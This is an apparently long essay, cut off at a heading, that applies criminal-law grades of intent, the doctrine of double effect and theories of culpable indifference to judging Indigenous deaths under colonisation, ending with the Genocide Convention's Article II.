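# Intent, Foreseeability and Culpable Indifference in Judging Colonial Mass Death

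## The question and the distinctions it needs

When European states colonised the Americas, Australia and large parts of Africa and the Pacific, a great many Indigenous people died. Disease caused many of the deaths, and hunger, forced labour, displacement and war caused others. Some colonists wrote that they wanted an Indigenous people gone, and some acted on that wish. But such documents are few compared with the number of dead, and for most of the deaths nobody can identify a person who was trying to cause them.

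Historians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to judge deaths of that kind. Some think such deaths can be genocide even if officials only foresaw them and did not seek them. Others think they were a different wrong, and then have to explain which one. The historian Jeffrey Ostler (2015), in *Evolving the discussion of what Columbus began*, called this the most intractable debate in American history and complained that it seems to demand one of two simplistic answers, "always" or "never".

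The positions are far apart. According to an article on History News Network, the writer Ward Churchill argued in a 1999 encyclopedia that extermination was the "express objective" of the US government. *Let's have a conversation about genocide*, on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, describes a history instructor at a state college in California who told his class that the word "genocide" did not apply at all, and a Native student who challenged him. The instructor's reasons were that there was no premeditated conspiracy and that most Native people died of disease.

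His point that there was no conspiracy concerns what people intended, while his point about disease concerns what caused the deaths. We can infer little about what anyone intended or foresaw from disease alone, because a person can spread it on purpose, crowd people together knowing they will catch it, or carry it ashore unknowingly.

### How many people died in the Americas

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) give a careful estimate of the deaths in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. They are geographers who needed population figures to test whether forest regrowth on abandoned farmland had lowered the carbon dioxide in the air. They combined 119 published estimates for seven regions in every possible way and added up each combination. The median total is 60.5 million people in the Americas in 1492, and half of the totals lie between 44.8 and 78.2 million.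 For 1600 they used six million, the median of five published figures. The difference is 54.5 million dead (39.0 to 72.4 million), or about 90 percent of the population. They name epidemics as the main cause, with war, slavery and famine adding to the loss.

The calculation in the paper's text gives 54.5 million, but its list of highlights gives 56 million, and the blog post *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019) reprints that list.

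Two cautions apply to either number. Koch and colleagues pooled all the earlier studies without judging their quality, so the range mostly reflects how far scholars disagree. The death toll is the difference between two population totals, so a child born in 1530 who died of measles at fifteen appears in neither.

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 vary widely. *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed*, a blog post, reports that estimates for Mexico alone differ by a factor of six. For the whole hemisphere, Smith (2019) recounts two anthropologists' estimates, 8.4 million by Alfred Kroeber in 1939 and 145 million by Henry Dobyns in the 1980s. Nobody took a census before the epidemics. Mexico's first comprehensive census dates from 1568, almost fifty years after the Spanish arrived and after a smallpox epidemic had killed perhaps 30 to 50 percent of the population.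 Scholars who assume that early colonial censuses reflect the population in 1492 therefore get low numbers, while those who work backwards from the censuses have to assume a death rate.

In 1966 Dobyns put the pre-Columbian population of the Americas at 90 to 112 million, a high estimate. McGraw Hill's textbook essay *The American Population before Columbus* explains that he assumed epidemics had killed 95 percent of the people, so he multiplied the best later count by 20. Had he assumed 90 percent, he would have multiplied by 10 and got half as many. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones made a low estimate for Mexico in their 1978 population atlas, preferring five million to thirty million partly because they thought a fall from thirty million was improbable. Both estimates rely on a prior view about the death rate, so a death rate calculated from either one is not an independent finding.

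The historian David Henige thinks this sort of arithmetic cannot be fixed. In *Numbers From Nowhere*, he argues that the high counts rest on meagre and often wrong data, and that extrapolating from that data is subjective however mathematical it looks. Estimates for the island of Hispaniola partly support him, since scholars working from the same friar's report have put its population at anything from 60,000 to 8 million. More recently, Fernlund has argued on the website History Reclaimed that genetic data are lowering the estimates again.

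Even on the lowest estimate, the loss was catastrophic. If Kroeber's 8.4 million is right and six million people remained in 1600, the population fell by 2.4 million, or 29 percent. But the size of the loss doesn't show what anyone intended.

### From purpose to accident

Criminal lawyers have the most exact vocabulary for states of mind. In American law, much of it comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code has four grades of culpability.

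Purpose, or direct intent, means acting in order to bring about a result. The result is the person's "conscious object", whether they want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. A nephew who poisons his uncle for the inheritance kills on purpose, even if he would have been just as happy to get the money another way.

Knowledge, also called oblique intent, means acting while practically certain that a result will follow, but without seeking it. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, gives the example of a soldier who destroys a building knowing that there are civilians inside, though he does not wish them dead.

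Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient also consciously risks causing death, but isn't reckless if the risk is justified. Negligence means failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

Blameless accident comes below negligence, and Queensland's criminal law has a useful test for it. Queensland Courts' *Accident*, the state's guidance for judges, treats a consequence as an accident if the person neither intended nor foresaw it and an ordinary person in the same position would not have foreseen it as a possibility. Remote and speculative possibilities do not count.

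Under the Code's four grades of culpability, proof of a higher grade also establishes the lower ones. If a crime requires recklessness, for example, proof of knowledge or purpose is enough. This is useful for historians too, because someone who cannot prove that a governor wanted people dead may still be able to show that he was at least reckless.

Lawyers in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe call purpose *dolus directus* of the first degree and knowledge *dolus directus* of the second degree. They also use a third category, *dolus eventualis*, which has no exact English counterpart. It applies when a person sees that the result may follow and reconciles himself to it, whereas a merely reckless person is aware of the risk but need not have accepted the outcome. *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* (Off, 2023) notes that German law has no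 category of recklessness and treats *dolus eventualis* as a form of intent. In South Africa, *dolus eventualis* satisfies the intent requirement for murder.

Two people can agree on everything a colonial governor thought and still disagree about whether he "intended" the deaths, because "intent" has more than one legal meaning. In the *Model Penal Code* it means purpose only. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person also intends a consequence if he is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

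Motive, as distinct from intent, is the reason a person has for wanting a result. Prosecutors seldom have to prove it, though Queensland Courts' *Intention* allows juries to treat a motive, or the lack of one, as evidence. The distinction matters for colonial history because people often say that the colonists wanted the land and not the deaths. That can mean that colonists killed people to clear the land, in which case greed was the motive and the killing was still intentional. Or it can mean that they took the land and that deaths followed which they would gladly have avoided, in which case they could be charged at most with knowing that people would die. Ostler found that, from the 1750s on, many Native speakers in the Ohio Valley and around the lower Great Lakes accused Europeans of intending to kill them all for their land. Whether they were right depends on the evidence in each case,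 but proof that the colonists were greedy does not refute the accusation.

Foresight also differs from foreseeability. A person foresaw a result if he predicted it himself, while a result was foreseeable if someone with the knowledge then available could have predicted it. In one Queensland case, a man lying on his back in the dark waved a meat cleaver about during a scuffle and cut another man's arm badly. The judges did not need to establish what he had foreseen, because an ordinary person in his position would have seen that serious injury was possible. Historians who show that doctors of the time understood a danger have established foreseeability. To show that a governor had the danger in mind, they also need his letters, or at least evidence that somebody warned him.

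Lawyers call the case in between wilful blindness. According to Badar, English and Canadian courts treat a person as knowing the truth if he suspects it and declines to ask because he would rather not know. Under this rule, an official who leaves the surgeon's report unopened because he can guess what is in it would count as knowing its contents.

### Five officials and one valley

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. In each of five versions of the same event, a different colonial official orders soldiers to move 10,000 people to an unhealthy valley, where 4,000 of them die of fever.

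| Official | What the official thinks about the deaths | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wants the people dead, and chooses the valley because it will kill them | Purpose |
| B | Wants their farmland, and is certain that thousands will die, without wanting them to | Knowledge |
| C | Has heard about the fever, sees a serious risk and goes ahead, hoping for the best | Recklessness |
| D | Never thinks about fever, though any reasonable official would have asked | Negligence |
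| E | Could not have known, because nobody then had any reason to suspect the valley | Blameless accident |

The difference between A and B shows up if everyone unexpectedly survives. A's plan has failed. B has the farmland and is perhaps relieved.

A German lawyer would want to know more about C's state of mind. C has *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent, if he has accepted that people may die, but not if he sincerely trusts that the fever will not reach the valley. Under the American Code he is reckless in either case.

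E is blameless for the deaths, but that does not excuse him for driving 10,000 people from their homes. Under Queensland law, a man who punches someone cannot plead accident if the victim dies because of a hidden weakness in a blood vessel of the brain, even though nobody could have known about the weakness. He should not have thrown the punch. This rule does not settle the moral question of whether similar reasoning should apply to colonists who unlawfully seized land and brought unfamiliar germs with them, but it is a reason not to excuse E too quickly.

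B, C and perhaps D may also have shown culpable indifference, a blameworthy lack of concern that the grades do not cover. Each might have acted differently if he had given the lives of those 10,000 people their proper weight. Culpable indifference differs from hostility because an indifferent official does not want anyone harmed or gone.

Officials can also move from one row of the table to another. Suppose E's soldiers report 500 deaths in the first month and he keeps everyone in the valley anyway. He can no longer plead that he could not have known, and from then on he is reckless or worse. Colonisation went on for centuries, so the real cases are more like this than like a single order, and an official may be culpable for a later epidemic even if he was innocent of the first.

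A historian, though, finds the same order, the same route and the same graves in all five cases. To tell the officials apart, she needs whatever they wrote, the warnings that reached them, the other places they could have chosen, and what they did once people began to die. Where those records are missing, she may be able to conclude only that the official was somewhere between B and D.

### Three uses of the word genocide

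Even a complete record would not end the argument, because people use "genocide" in at least three ways.

The legal definition comes from the Genocide Convention of 1948, which requires special intent (*dolus specialis*): the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Even A may lack this intent. If he wants these particular people dead because they rebelled, and does not care what group they belong to, he is guilty of mass murder but not genocide. The Convention is also not retroactive, so no court could try a colonial official of the 1760s under it. Historians use its definition anyway, and Kiernan, Madley and Taylor defend this in their *Introduction to Volume II* of *The Cambridge World History of Genocide* because it lets them compare cases across time on consistent terms. They also point out that the Convention does not require a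 motive.

Scholars define genocide in several ways. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish jurist who coined the word, used it in 1944 to mean the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group, and he included measures that weaken a group's political, social and cultural life. Kiernan and colleagues count at least 22 alternative definitions since 1959. Some of them lower the requirement of intent, and a structural account lowers it drastically by locating genocide in how a system works, whatever any individual intended.

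The political scientist Scott Straus observes in *Genocide in Ukraine* that in everyday use, "genocide" stands for many people for the worst that humans do to each other, with the Holocaust as the model. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* describes this popular understanding as broader than the law, which is true of intent and of which groups count. But Straus points out that the legal definition is broader in one respect, because only one of its five acts, killing, has to involve murder. Forcibly transferring children from one group to another is enough if the intent is there.

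The California instructor conflates these meanings. A premeditated conspiracy fits the everyday picture of genocide, which is shaped by the Holocaust. The Convention's definition does not require one, although courts have in practice associated genocidal intent with a plan or policy. Even if the deaths from disease, which were the majority, fall outside the legal definition, particular massacres or removals may still fall inside it.

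The three uses of "genocide" differ most in Official B's case. Someone speaking loosely may well call what he did genocide, because he sent thousands of people away, certain that they would die. A scholar who studies systems may agree, but because the colony could not have expanded without removals like his. A lawyer will ask whether certainty that a group will die can count as intent to destroy it, and lawyers disagree about that.

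## Intended death, foreseen death and culpable indifference in moral philosophy

The case of Official B, who is certain that thousands of people will die but does not want them to, raises an old problem in moral philosophy. Thomas Aquinas addressed a version of it in the thirteenth century, when he argued that a man may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life, because one act can have two effects and he intends only one of them. Aquinas added that a man who uses more violence than he needs acts wrongly, however good his intention.

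Later Catholic writers turned this idea into the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause a death as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same death as a means to the same good. The doctrine counts a death as intended whether it is an end or a means, so it distinguishes causing a death on purpose from merely knowing that one's act will cause it.

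### Two bombers and a settler government

In its traditional form the doctrine has four conditions, and an act has to meet all of them:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if he could get the good effect without it.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

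Philosophers usually test these conditions on two wartime pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will lose heart and surrender. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live beside it. Suppose each kills 500 people and was certain beforehand that he would. The terror bomber fails condition 3, because he uses the deaths to bring about the surrender. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that even if he regrets the deaths, his regret does not make the bombing permissible. The tactical bomber passes condition 3, because his plan would have worked just as well if no civilians had been nearby.

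The pilot still has to show that destroying the target was worth 500 lives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that the pilot must also accept some extra danger to himself to reduce the number of deaths. Under the customary law of war, attackers must take all feasible precautions and, unless circumstances prevent it, warn civilians. A pilot who could have warned the town but didn't bother to cannot use double effect to justify the deaths.

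Suppose a settler government wants a fertile plain that feeds the people who live there. The officials know that many of them will starve once farmers fence it, but do not want anyone to starve. On condition 3 the officials look like the tactical bomber, because the fences give the farmers the land and the deaths contribute nothing. But if the plain belongs to the people living on it, taking it is wrong in itself, and the act fails condition 1. Under condition 2 the officials must look for a way to get farmland without the deaths, such as buying part of the plain or leaving the hunting grounds open. Under condition 4 they would have to show that the new farms justified thousands of deaths, and it is hard to see how they could.

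Anyone who defends colonial officials on the ground that they never meant people to die has dealt with only part of the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the idea that lack of intent is enough to justify a death as a common misreading, and gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine without intending to kill the patient.

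### How narrowly may an agent describe what he intends?

Even the terror bomber is a difficult case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out in 1981 that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they then came back to life. Perhaps, then, he intends only that they seem dead, and merely foresees that they will actually die.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, take a similar example from Philippa Foot. Explorers are trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. But she conceded that defenders of double effect would have trouble saying how close a death must be to what someone aims at to count as part of the aim. Philosophers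 call this the problem of closeness.

A militia that shoots its way through a camp to clear land could also claim that it did not intend the deaths. Its officers need the people gone, and their plan would succeed just as well if the dead revived in another country. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) argues that if people may describe their intentions this narrowly, almost any killing can count as unintended, because hardly any plan strictly requires a death. Double effect would then condemn very little.

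Some defenders, including William FitzPatrick in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, try to close the gap by distinguishing what an act consists in from what it causes. A man's death consists in his being blown to pieces, rather than being a later effect of it, so anyone who intends the one intends the other. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* asks how far the ordinary concept of intention can support the doctrine, and in ordinary speech the explorers' excuse is plainly bad.

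These answers deal with the militia well enough, but they don't cover the officials who fence the plain. Losing a hunting ground causes starvation only weeks or months later, and somebody could send food in the meantime, so the deaths are still a side effect.

McMahan doubts that closeness can establish an intention to kill even in the bomber's case. Suppose a woman's only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. If killing is so close to making people seem dead that the bomber must intend it, then killing is surely just as close to stopping the attacker, and she must intend to kill him. But Aquinas's followers want to say that she intends only to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no clear solution has emerged.

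### Using people, removing them and disregarding them

The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried in 1989 to do without closeness. He asked how the victims figure in the agent's plan rather than whether the agent intended the harm. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm from it. In indirect agency, either he plans no such involvement or their harm does not come from it. Quinn held that direct agency needs more justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he means his bombs to hit the civilians, whether or not he needs them dead.

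Quinn also divided direct agency into an opportunistic kind, which benefits from the victims' presence, and an eliminative kind, which removes them as obstacles.

| How the people figure in the plan | Quinn's term | A colonial example |
|---|---|---|
| Their presence is useful | Opportunistic direct agency | Officials force people to work in a mine, and the work kills them |
| They are in the way | Eliminative direct agency | Soldiers drive people off land that settlers want, and they die on the road |
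| The plan does not depend on doing anything to them | Indirect agency | Settlers' cattle eat the plants that people live on, and they starve |

The test for whether an agent is using people or removing them is whether the agent would have been better off if those people had never been there. The mine would have had no workers, so its owners were using people. The settlers would have had the land without a struggle, so they were removing people.

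A government that moves people to take their land, and kills them by doing so, can therefore be engaged in direct agency even if it doesn't want them dead. Under the traditional doctrine, everything depended on whether officials intended the deaths, but in Quinn's version it can be enough that they intended the removal.

Fischer and colleagues object with a story that happens to have the structure of a forced removal. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he persuades Sam to leave by inventing some music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing on the road there. He foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. By Quinn's definition this is direct agency. Yet Jack has no use for Sam's death, and his motives have the same structure as the tactical bomber's. (Fischer and colleagues are not saying that Jack did nothing wrong.)

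Quinn could answer that only Sam's absence served Jack's purpose, and that the road killed Sam. But then the terror bomber can answer that only the appearance of death served his purpose, which brings back the problem of closeness. A colonial official could likewise argue that he only wanted the people off the plain, and that the fever in the valley killed them.

McMahan's own version of the doctrine is better suited to such cases. He counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends to affect a person in a way the agent believes is harmful or will, in the circumstances, cause serious harm or a high probability of it. He argues that intending such an effect is morally equivalent to intending the harm, because the agent knows he cannot have one without the other, though he allows in a note that aiming at the harm itself may be somewhat worse. On this view, officials who order a removal knowing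 it will kill people are in nearly the same moral position as officials who want the deaths.

According to McMahan, some facts cancel the objection to harming people in this way, including their consent and their own guilt. An official who called a removal a punishment for attacks on settlers would be appealing to guilt, but this justification could cover only those who had taken part in the attacks, not the children.

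The rule still does not cover the settlers with the cattle, because they had no plan for the people who gathered the plants and perhaps never thought about them.

Philosophers disagree about whether killing people to make use of them, called opportunistic killing, is worse than killing them to remove a threat or obstacle. Ross (2015), in *On Killing Threats as a Means*, reports that most philosophers who reject consequentialism give this difference some weight, and argues that they are mistaken. He is replying to Jonathan Quong, who used the difference to explain why a person may kill someone who innocently threatens his life but may not kill a bystander to save himself. McMahan had raised a difficulty for this kind of view. Someone running from a maniac may not push a bystander off a narrow bridge, although the bystander is only an obstacle. Quong replied that the bystander has a rightful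 claim to the space he stands in, so taking that space and killing him uses what is his against him and is therefore opportunistic.

If Quong is right, killing people for their land is also a way of using them, because the killers profit from something the victims own. Ross doubts that rights over one's own person extend to property in this way. He also points out that someone can remove people without killing them, for instance by frightening them into moving or by buying the property they live on. So a document showing that a governor wanted a people gone from a district is good evidence that he meant to remove them, but it is not by itself evidence that he meant them to die.

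### Does intention bear on the act or on the person?

All these writers assume that the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it matters. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick gave it much less weight. In 1789 Bentham distinguished direct from oblique intention and counted foreseen results as intentional. Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that in moral discussion we should treat everything a person foresees as certain or probable as part of what he intends. His example was a revolutionary who blows up a train to kill an emperor. The revolutionary may not want to kill the other passengers and may think their deaths regrettable, but it would be absurd for him to say that he didn't intend them. If the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, whether the settler government may take the plain doesn't depend on whether it wants the deaths.

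Defenders of double effect can accept much of this. They too hold people responsible for deaths they foresee causing, and they would condemn Sidgwick's revolutionary because he killed a trainload of people when his target was only one of them. But they also hold that causing death as a means needs a stronger justification than causing it as a side effect.

A different criticism came from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who was not a utilitarian. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would be intending as he dropped the bombs. The factory, the hospital and the danger to the children are the same whatever he intends. Thomson concluded that his intention bears on what sort of person he is, not on whether he may drop the bombs. T. M. Scanlon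 argued similarly in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a bad intention can show what is wrong with someone's reasoning without making an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

McMahan offers a pair of cases against them. A man asks his rich uncle to run out in a storm and roll up the car windows, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike. If the nephew only wants the windows closed, he does nothing wrong. If he sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him, McMahan thinks the intention changes the morality of the act completely. Thomson could answer that the nephew is a dreadful person who made a harmless request, so the example won't persuade anyone who already agrees with her.

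Defenders have also argued that a person who intends harm adjusts his actions to bring it about. If the civilians move to the next town, the terror bomber follows them, while the tactical bomber still targets the factory. Steinhoff (2018), in *Wild Goose Chase*, denies that this explains why intending harm as a means should always be wrong, and finds no other successful rationale for the doctrine. Historians can still use the point as evidence of intention. A government that wants only land has no reason to chase people once they have left it, so if a government's soldiers pursue survivors into country that no settler wants, it probably wanted more than land.

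Quinn's own rationale was that direct agency treats the victims as if they were there for the agent's purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that people can do permissible things for the reasons Quinn objects to. If those reasons made an act wrong, these permissible acts would be wrong too. She argues against double effect as a criterion of wrong action, but her argument leaves room for it as a test of character.

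There is also some evidence that people's moral verdicts influence what they call intentional. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a new programme after hearing that it will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. 82 percent of those asked said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment, and he still didn't care, only 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. Two historians who disagree about whether officials "intended" a famine may therefore agree about what the officials thought but disagree about how much to blame them.

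The settler government's officials should not have taken the plain, whether we follow Sidgwick, Thomson or the traditional doctrine, so this dispute matters less in their case than it may seem. How badly we should think of them is still an open question, and the answer depends partly on how much they cared about the people who lived there.

### What culpable indifference is

P. F. Strawson gave the standard account of why this matters in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". He argued that blame is a response to the quality of other people's will towards us, which he describes, in the passage that Gunnemyr and Touborg quote, as "good or ill will or indifference or lack of concern". If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident, out of malice or because he didn't care that I was there, but I will resent both the malice and the disregard.

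Culpable indifference is a blameworthy lack of concern, and it must show in what a person does or fails to do. A man who feels nothing as he watches someone else commit a murder is callous, but his callousness did not cause the death.

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan base a whole theory of criminal law on insufficient concern. They measure it by weighing the risks a person believed he was imposing on others against his reasons for imposing them. Driving dangerously fast for a bet shows insufficient concern, but driving at the same speed to get a dying child to hospital may not. On this view, purpose and knowledge are forms of recklessness in which the believed risk is very high or the reason is very bad.

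In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons describes two further parts of their view. They think a person deserves the same punishment whether or not the harm occurs, so an official who sends people to a fever valley is just as culpable if by luck they all survive. They also think nobody is culpable for a risk he was unaware of. On this view, an official who never thought about fever is not culpable, even if he never thought about it because the people meant nothing to him.

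Kenneth Simons, a law professor, has long argued that indifference differs from recklessness because recklessness, in the ordinary legal sense, depends on what a person believed, while indifference depends on what he cared about. Two officials might both think that a removal has a 20 percent chance of starting an epidemic. One would have called it off at 50 percent, while the other would have gone ahead even if he had been certain of an epidemic. Both are reckless, but the second is indifferent in a way that the first is not. In *When is strict criminal liability just?*, Simons recalls his earlier argument that nobody deserves punishment without at least some form of culpable indifference.

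American law treats the worst cases of indifference to life as murder. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it is murder, the same crime as killing on purpose, if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In older cases, courts reached similar results under the name of depraved-heart murder. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a seventeen-year-old in Pennsylvania killed a thirteen-year-old friend in a kind of Russian roulette, holding a revolver against him and pulling the trigger three times. The state's supreme court upheld his murder conviction even though he bore the boy no ill will.

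### Would they have done it to their own people?

Writers on colonial history often test for indifference by asking whether the officials would have acted the same way if the victims had been their own people. If several thousand poor farmers from the officials' home country had been living on the plain, the officials might have let them stay, or fenced the land and sent food. If so, they knew how to take starvation seriously but didn't do so for these victims. The test is also a reply to the complaint that we are judging the past by modern standards, because it holds the officials to a standard they applied to others.

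The test's most serious weakness is that a government may pass because it treats its own poor just as callously. A ruler who would have let anyone starve is no less indifferent than one who discriminates, so passing the test doesn't clear officials, though failing it counts against them.

A difference in treatment does not always show a culpable lack of concern. Most people think that a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners, at least when it is handing out aid. This excuse is much weaker when the government caused the hunger, since nobody may starve people because they are foreigners. Officials who spared their own people may also have done so out of fear, because farmers from their own country could have voted, sued or written to the newspapers. If we imagine such farmers as the victims, we also imagine victims with more power, and the officials may have cared equally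 little about the lives of both groups.

The test does not separate indifference from hostility either, because someone who hated the victims would also have spared his own people. Since nobody can run the test, a historian needs a real comparison, ideally the same government facing a similar shortage among settlers in the same years, and often there isn't one.

Simons has examined two more exact versions. The first depends on whether the person would have taken the risk even if he had been more confident that it would end in harm, as with the two officials and the epidemic. Critics object that this punishes people for their character, since it depends on what they would have done in a situation they never faced. The second depends on how far someone's conduct fell short of what a person with proper concern would have done. This version is limited to conduct but vague, and Simons suggests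 making it more definite with particular signs: whether the person meant to create the risk, whether he was already doing something illegal or immoral, and whether he made any effort to prevent the harm. Historians can answer these questions more easily, using orders, ration lists and replies to complaints.

### Not knowing, and not caring to know

Officials may also say that they did not know people were dying. The law on wilful blindness covers an official who suspected it and took care not to find out. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it isn't. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court added that he must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. A governor who hears rumours of deaths at a camp and orders the doctor to stop sending figures would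 meet both requirements. Alexander and Ferzan can condemn him too, because he is aware of the risk.

The exception for a person who actually believes otherwise would also excuse someone who has talked himself into that belief. The mathematician W. K. Clifford described such a person in an 1877 essay. A shipowner doubts that an old ship is fit to carry emigrants across the sea. He talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages she has survived, and by the time she sails he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford still held him guilty of the deaths, because he had come by his belief dishonestly.

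Garvey's *What's Wrong with Involuntary Manslaughter?* describes two usual ways of justifying punishment for someone who did not know that he was endangering life. One is to look for an earlier culpable choice that caused the ignorance, such as skipping an inspection. The other is to ask what he would have chosen had he known, which brings back the difficulties of the counterfactual test. Garvey proposes instead that he is at fault for letting a desire shape his beliefs when he should have kept it in check, which fits the shipowner better.

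The hardest case to judge is an official who never thinks of the danger. His ignorance alone proves little, because he may have been overworked or stupid. It looks worse if he was ignorant only about some things. Suppose he asked about the soil, the price of fencing and whether the water was safe for horses, but never asked what the people already living there would eat. Since he asked careful questions about everything he valued, the best explanation for the omission is that he didn't care about those people.

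Alexander and Ferzan would still not call him culpable, because he was unaware of the risk when he acted. *Negligence and Culpability*, a reply to them, argues that a negligent person can be blameworthy without deserving punishment. This distinction suits colonial history because a governor who died in 1850 can no longer be punished, so the only question is whether to blame him.

### Whether indifference can be as bad as hostility

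The following argument has three premises:

1. How blameworthy a killer is depends on what he knew and on how he weighed the victims' lives against his reasons for acting.
2. An indifferent killer can know everything that a hostile one knows, and can give the victims' lives just as little weight as a reason to stop.
3. Wanting the victims dead makes a killing worse, but other features of a killing can matter more.

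If all three are true, some indifferent killings are as bad as some hostile ones, or worse.

Someone who thinks only a wish to harm makes a killer truly wicked might reject the claim about knowledge and weighing. He would then have to say Malone's murder conviction was a mistake and Clifford's shipowner was merely careless. A strict utilitarian might also reject the claim, because he judges acts by their results. But he has no reason to treat hostile killings as worse than indifferent ones when the same number of people die.

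The claim that indifferent people can give lives no weight is true of only some officials. Many who cause deaths give the victims' lives a little weight, for example by sending some flour, though not enough, or by delaying a march until the snow has melted. They are less indifferent than someone who sends nothing, so the argument applies less strongly to them.

The most disputable step is weighing hostility against everything else. If two officials seize the same plain, equally certain that the same number of people will starve, and one is also glad of it, he is surely the worse man, because he counts the deaths as a gain while the other gives them no weight. But real cases are seldom matched like this. A man who kills his brother's murderer out of hatred is hostile, and an official who lets thousands starve to save the cost of a few wagons of flour isn't, yet most people would think the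 official had done something much worse. He killed far more people, they had done nothing to him, and his reason was trivial.

Quinn might have resisted. He granted that an agent of indirect harm may treat people as though their deaths did not much matter, which is already morally questionable. But he thought that direct agency adds a further insult by giving the victims a role that serves the agent's purpose. Fischer and colleagues describe a case that points the other way. A bomb is about to go off beside some valuable books, so we carry it to the far end of the library and leave it on the table where Mary is working. We could have told her to leave or put the bomb somewhere else, but we do neither. They think our treatment of Mary is so objectionable partly because her death is of no use to us, whereas a terror bomber's victims at least die for something he thought important.

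The argument shows only that indifference *can* be as bad as hostility. It doesn't show how dangerous an indifferent agent is, which is what matters in the argument about AI. Two different wrongs can also be equally bad, so even if letting a people starve through indifference is as wicked as trying to destroy them, it doesn't follow that both are genocide.

### Can a government be indifferent?

The indifferent agents discussed so far have been individuals, but councils, companies and ministries made many colonial decisions. Some people think that only individuals have values, so an "indifferent government" can only be shorthand for indifferent officials. Levi (1982) reports that the economist James Buchanan contrasted this view with one on which a group has its own ordering of values, and that he saw nothing incoherent in treating a corporation as an agent that makes decisions to promote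 its values. If he is right, a colonial company could value its revenue and attach no value to the lives of the people on its land.

Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose a council of three will send food if people are starving and the colony can afford it.

| | Are the people starving? | Can the colony afford food? | Should it send food? |
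|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In separate majority votes, the council accepts that people are starving, accepts that it can afford to feed them, and refuses to feed them. Anyone reading the minutes would think the council indifferent. But a historian would be wrong to infer that its members were indifferent, because each would have voted for food if he had believed both that it was needed and that the colony could pay for it.

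A single vote of this kind may be an accident of procedure, which would not be enough to blame the council itself. If somebody points out the contradiction and the council lets the decision stand, it had the information and the means to correct itself, and that seems enough for blame. The same reasoning applies to a ministry in which one office moves people, another buys their rations and no one has the job of finding out whether they are alive. The ministry's response to other bad news is good evidence of whether it could have acted on the deaths. If it acts within a month on a fall in wool exports but has done nothing about ten years of reports of deaths, its inaction is not due to an inability to respond.

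A historian can blame both an institution and its members. Sceptics worry that blaming the institution excuses the members, and sometimes it does. But the historian can still blame the people who designed the reports, those who read them and those who could have asked for a count of the dead, each for what they knew and did. The historian can also blame the ministry for going on in the same way after all of them had been replaced.

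## What the Genocide Convention requires and how courts infer intent

To decide whether Official B committed genocide, a lawyer starts from Article II of the Genocide Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 9 December 1948. Besides special intent, the intent to destroy a protected group "in whole or in part" and "as such", the article requires one of five acts:

- (a) killing members of the group
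- (b) causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- (c) deliberately making the group live in conditions "calculated to bring about" its full or partial physical destruction
- (d) taking steps meant to stop the group from having children
- (e) forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

Genocide requires both the intent and the act, as Green points out in *Genocide, in all the circumstances*. An army can kill thousands of members of a group without committing genocide if it lacks that intent, and a minister who wants a group destroyed but does nothing about it has not committed genocide either.

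### The phrases of Article II

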